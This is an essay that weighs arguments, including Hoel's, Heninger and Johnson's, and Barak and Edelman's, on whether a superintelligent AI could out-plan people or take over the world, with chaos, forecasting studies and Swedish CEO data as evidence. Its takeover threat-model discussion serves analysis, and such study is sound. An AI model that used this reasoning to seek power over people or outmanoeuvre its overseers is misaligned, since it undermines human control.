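Competitors in business, war and politics can often bring in outside help or persuade others to change the rules, which the chess engine Leela can't do when it starts a game without its queen. Here, "smarter" means better at processing information and predicting events across many kinds of task.

A guaranteed score holds only if the payoff table includes everything the opponent can do, and nobody can list every possible move in a contest without fixed rules. For example, two bakeries on the same street may compete on price until one owner buys the other's building and raises the rent. One bakery may also have more savings than the other, and a road closure could ruin the better-run one.

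Nobody can calculate the value of a game without fixed rules, so we can't measure an edge in the strict sense. The closest substitute is to ask whether a smarter player does better than a less intelligent one would from the same starting point.

### Does a larger choice of moves favour skill?

Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on subjects including AI safety, has a term for settings like this. According to its page *Rich domain*, a domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that two things are true:

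1. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search it for all the best ones.
2. What we know about how the domain works doesn't let us easily prove that some event can't happen, or that no strategy could reach some goal.

The page's examples are tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games, then tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the Internet and the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go because the players can do more than draw noughts and crosses. One could bribe the other, or alter the paper while the other looks away.

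A child who can draw every game of tic-tac-toe against a genius has no guarantee against tricks outside the rules. A larger choice of moves therefore leaves more room for skill, but being unable to rule out a winning move doesn't show that one exists. A rich domain is defined by what people can search and prove, and the page recommends caution on that basis when a smarter agent might look for loopholes. The weaker player also has more options in a rich domain, such as calling for help or refusing to play.

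A second page, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, describes how good an agent must be before people should stop expecting to outdo it. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you in some domain if you can't predict the direction of its errors. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always satisfies its own preferences at least as well as the best one you can think of in that domain.

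Neither kind of efficiency requires perfect knowledge. An efficient agent may misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you can't tell beforehand whether its estimate is too high or too low. Arbital compares this to short-term share prices, which are sometimes badly wrong, though nobody can reliably predict a 10 percent change in a large American company's share price over the next month.

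Arbital also says that an ordinary person should regard a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient. The ring attack on KataGo is a reason to be careful with such judgments. KataGo wasn't efficient relative to amateurs who had learned the attack, because they could predict a mistake it would make.

Companies aren't efficient either. A company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had long seen the mistake but had no way to profit from correcting it. A smarter competitor could therefore win without being fully efficient itself. It could make errors that its rivals noticed, as long as their own errors were worse.

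An efficient agent can also lose, because the definition compares its strategy only with others available from the same position, and all of them may lose.

### Positions with no winning move

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines an AI 100 times smarter than people at every kind of problem they work on. He argues that even an inexperienced player could beat it at chess if it had only a king and pawns. In the strategy video game StarCraft, he thinks it would probably lose consistently to great human players if it started 30 seconds late. Even if it thought 100 times faster than they do, its side of the game would run at the same speed as theirs.

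Hoel's main example is an imaginary game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation without dying. He argues that no strategy can win it consistently. In his view, intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because noise grows, information is missing, and numbers and resources matter more.

Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns. By the usual count, that handicap removes 31 of a side's 39 points of material. But people judge smaller handicaps poorly. Some grandmasters, for example, lost to Leela despite starting with an extra rook. Hoel's figure of 30 seconds for StarCraft is only a guess, since he reports no matches with a delayed start.

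Resources can also change during a contest. Suppose a newcomer starts with 1 percent of its rival's resources, and the rival's grow by 5 percent a year:

| Newcomer's growth per year | Time to catch up |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 99 years |
| 20% | 34 years |
| 100% | 7 years |

A smarter player who can grow faster may therefore escape from a position that looked hopeless, if the rival doesn't step in first. A rival with 100 times the resources can probably stop a newcomer it has noticed. One of Hoel's readers points out that conquerors such as Genghis Khan and Alexander began with vast resources, which supports Hoel's argument. Another thinks people are more likely to hand over their decisions to a superior AI than to lose a war against it. In that case, the AI would never have to play Conquer the World from Hoel's starting position.

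### How far ahead anyone can see

Hoel asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather. Weather is a standard example of a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that such systems limit prediction in a way that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate.

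Pinball shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay that replies to arguments of this kind, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round bumpers. If the starting uncertainty is $e$, the number of collisions before it reaches some larger size $E$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(E/e)}{\log 5}$$

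Suppose a prediction becomes useless once the uncertainty reaches one centimetre:

| Starting uncertainty | Collisions before the prediction is useless |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 millimetres | 2.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 5.7 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.0 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.4 |

Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely extends the prediction of its path by fewer than nine collisions. Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return. At the scale of atoms, quantum effects add uncertainty that no instrument can remove.

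AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of the same research project, compares three games. In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence has no room to improve on people because the game is too easy. In pinball, it can't plan past a few bounces because the motion is too hard to predict. Chess is difficult but predictable, so a superintelligence has plenty of room to play better than people.

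Some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next summer, but climate records give the chance of rain. A smarter forecaster might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, even a very smart opponent couldn't plan a manipulation that depended on exactly how someone would react to each sentence. Simpler methods could still work, because much of what people do is predictable, such as most employees turning up for work tomorrow.

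### Does long-range strategy reward extra intelligence?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, use the limits of prediction to argue that a very capable AI wouldn't necessarily out-plan people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The further ahead anyone looks, the more uncertain events become.
2. Past some horizon, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only limited skill to use.
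3. The leaders of companies and countries choose strategies that take years to work and depend on how many other people behave, so much of what matters to them lies near or past the horizon.
4. Extra intelligence therefore gains them less than it gains an engineer, whose work other people can check soon after it is finished.
5. The AI's opponents would be people with AI tools for short-range work, so its remaining advantage would be in long-range planning, where extra intelligence is worth least.

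Barak and Edelman classify winning a chess game or designing a bridge as short-term goals, and planning how to maximise a company's value over the next decade as a long-term one. They expect AI to help most with problems that are neither trivial nor hopelessly uncertain.

Barak and Edelman compare two firms, one run by an AI and the other by a person with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human boss could judge the reasoning and check the results. The AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by a huge tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work well in a noisy world, or that a sensible board would trust them. They add that none of their claims is proven, and according to a note on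 the LessWrong version of the essay, the views are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.

In the discussion there, Vanessa Kosoy objects that the argument misapplies chaos theory. A chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds eventually loses all trace of how it started. Wealth and technology have instead kept growing for a long time, so a plan to build them up can have lasting effects. Barak replies that long-run trends are predictable, but that fairly simple rules capture them best and complex rules are more sensitive to noise.

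AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but corrects its second step. Finding a good rule of thumb and knowing when to apply it can take great skill, even where detailed prediction is impossible. Chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between a superintelligence and people with AI tools may be smaller than one might expect, but probably isn't close to zero.

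### What Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The Swedish army tested nearly all young men at about age 18 and scored their cognitive ability from 1 to 9. The table gives the average score of men who later worked in each occupation.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
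| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The people with the longest planning horizons score lower than doctors and economists, although most earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, who would average close to 9 on this scale. They also doubt that companies that pay their chief executives so much are overlooking smarter candidates.

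But a modest average doesn't show that extra intelligence stops helping. One of the essay's readers points out that if companies also select for anything else, that will pull down the average intelligence of the people they choose. Suppose success depends equally on $n$ unrelated traits, and companies choose the top 1 percent of people on the total. On each trait, those people will then average

$$\frac{2.67}{\sqrt{n}}$$

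standard deviations above the mean. With two traits, this is 1.9. With ten, it is 0.84, almost exactly the figure for CEOs of large companies. In this example, intelligence is just as useful at the top of the range as in the middle.

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), a larger study of Swedish executives, fits this explanation fairly well. It examined the cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height of male CEOs at age 18. The median CEO of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on the three traits combined, and noncognitive ability most distinguished CEOs from other skilled professionals. Pay rose almost in a straight line with the traits, with no sign of levelling off, but the correlation was fairly weak. In the 2014 version of the paper, the traits accounted for less than a quarter of the pay gap between CEOs and the general population.

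The occupations also attract different people. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the smartest people may not want a chief executive's pressure and uncertainty. Among CEOs, average scores rise with company size. We would expect the opposite if extra intelligence mattered less in jobs that involve more people and longer plans, although large companies can also be choosier about whom they hire.

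The data show that a high test score isn't enough to put someone in charge of a large company. They don't measure how much better a company would do under a smarter leader. They also can't show what would happen at levels of intelligence far above the human range, because the sample included no one at those levels.

### Better forecasters see further

Forecasting contests test the argument more directly, because they measure how well people of different ability predict the same events. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, agrees that prediction has limits but argues that people may be far from them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts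 who could read classified information.

The project used the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast is from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to the outcome that occurred scores

$$2(1-p)^2$$

so 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5. By the end of the first year, superforecasters had a score of 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. These are the scores of someone who always gave the true outcome 65 percent and 57 percent respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.07, equivalent to 81 percent. Some of that improvement may reflect easier questions.

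Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days, so differences in skill can change how far ahead people can forecast by at least a factor of three. If a general can forecast a break in a storm six days ahead and the enemy only five, the extra day could decide a battle, even though neither can forecast the weather two weeks ahead.

These results don't show that the prediction horizon can be extended indefinitely. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the project, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Sotala also cites research on why experience makes people better at some jobs than at others. Weather forecasters improve because they soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never learn the answer. Lack of feedback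 may therefore limit a smarter player in politics or business before lack of intelligence does.

Skill still helps when outcomes are uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, give poker and warfare as examples of very uncertain activities that still have better and worse moves. A good poker player can't predict the next card but does better than a weaker one over many hands.

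### Steering what nobody can predict

Barak and Edelman assume in their third step that a long-range plan depends on long-range predictions, but a player can often reach a distant goal by making frequent corrections instead. Suppose a current pushes a boat one kilometre to the left or right each day, at random. After 100 days without steering, the boat will typically be about 10 kilometres off course. A navigator who corrects the boat's position every evening will never be more than one kilometre off, even though nobody can predict the current. One who corrects it only once a week will typically be about 2.6 kilometres off just before each correction.

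*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which is chaotic but can be held upright by rapid vibration. Skilled pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so it rarely reaches the chaotic parts of the table. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a capable planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

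*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if chaos made planning useless, people couldn't plan either. Anyone claiming that a smarter agent would gain nothing would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. This is a good answer to the view that chaos rules out superhuman planning altogether, but a weaker one to Barak and Edelman, who claim only that extra intelligence has diminishing returns.

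Control has limits too. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require new adjustments every day. In a contest, a rival may also be trying to control the outcome. If the rival can push the boat three kilometres off course each day and the navigator can correct only one, better navigation won't keep it on course. In that case, Hoel is right that numbers and resources decide the result.

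Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence helps much with persuasion, and they give the example of trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone. A reader replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting the bone, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Neither method requires a detailed prediction of the dog's behaviour.

### When the weaker side has good tools

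The fifth step of Barak and Edelman's argument, which doesn't depend on chaos, is that the weaker side can use tools too. For example, someone who can't multiply as fast as a calculator can buy one. If both sides have the same engineering and forecasting tools, the smarter side keeps an advantage only in what the tools can't do. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people build software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would protect them from both human and AI attackers.

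A security proof, like a minimax guarantee, covers only the attacks its model allows. A proof about a program may not help if the attacker finds a fault in the chip that runs it. Someone also has to define "secure", and the smarter side may be better at spotting what the definition leaves out.

Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the people no longer added anything. But chess is a short-term task by Barak and Edelman's definition, so they would expect people to fall behind there first.

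The weaker side can also copy a good move once it has seen one. Barak and Edelman point out that it took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. Copying makes many discoveries a temporary advantage in business, where competition continues for years. It is less useful when the first surprise settles the contest, or when the rival has already made a binding commitment.

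Another reader of the essay thinks people with AI advisers might beat an equally capable AI acting alone because others would trust them more. In business and politics, trust helps people get loans, votes and allies, and a player who seems too clever may get fewer of them.
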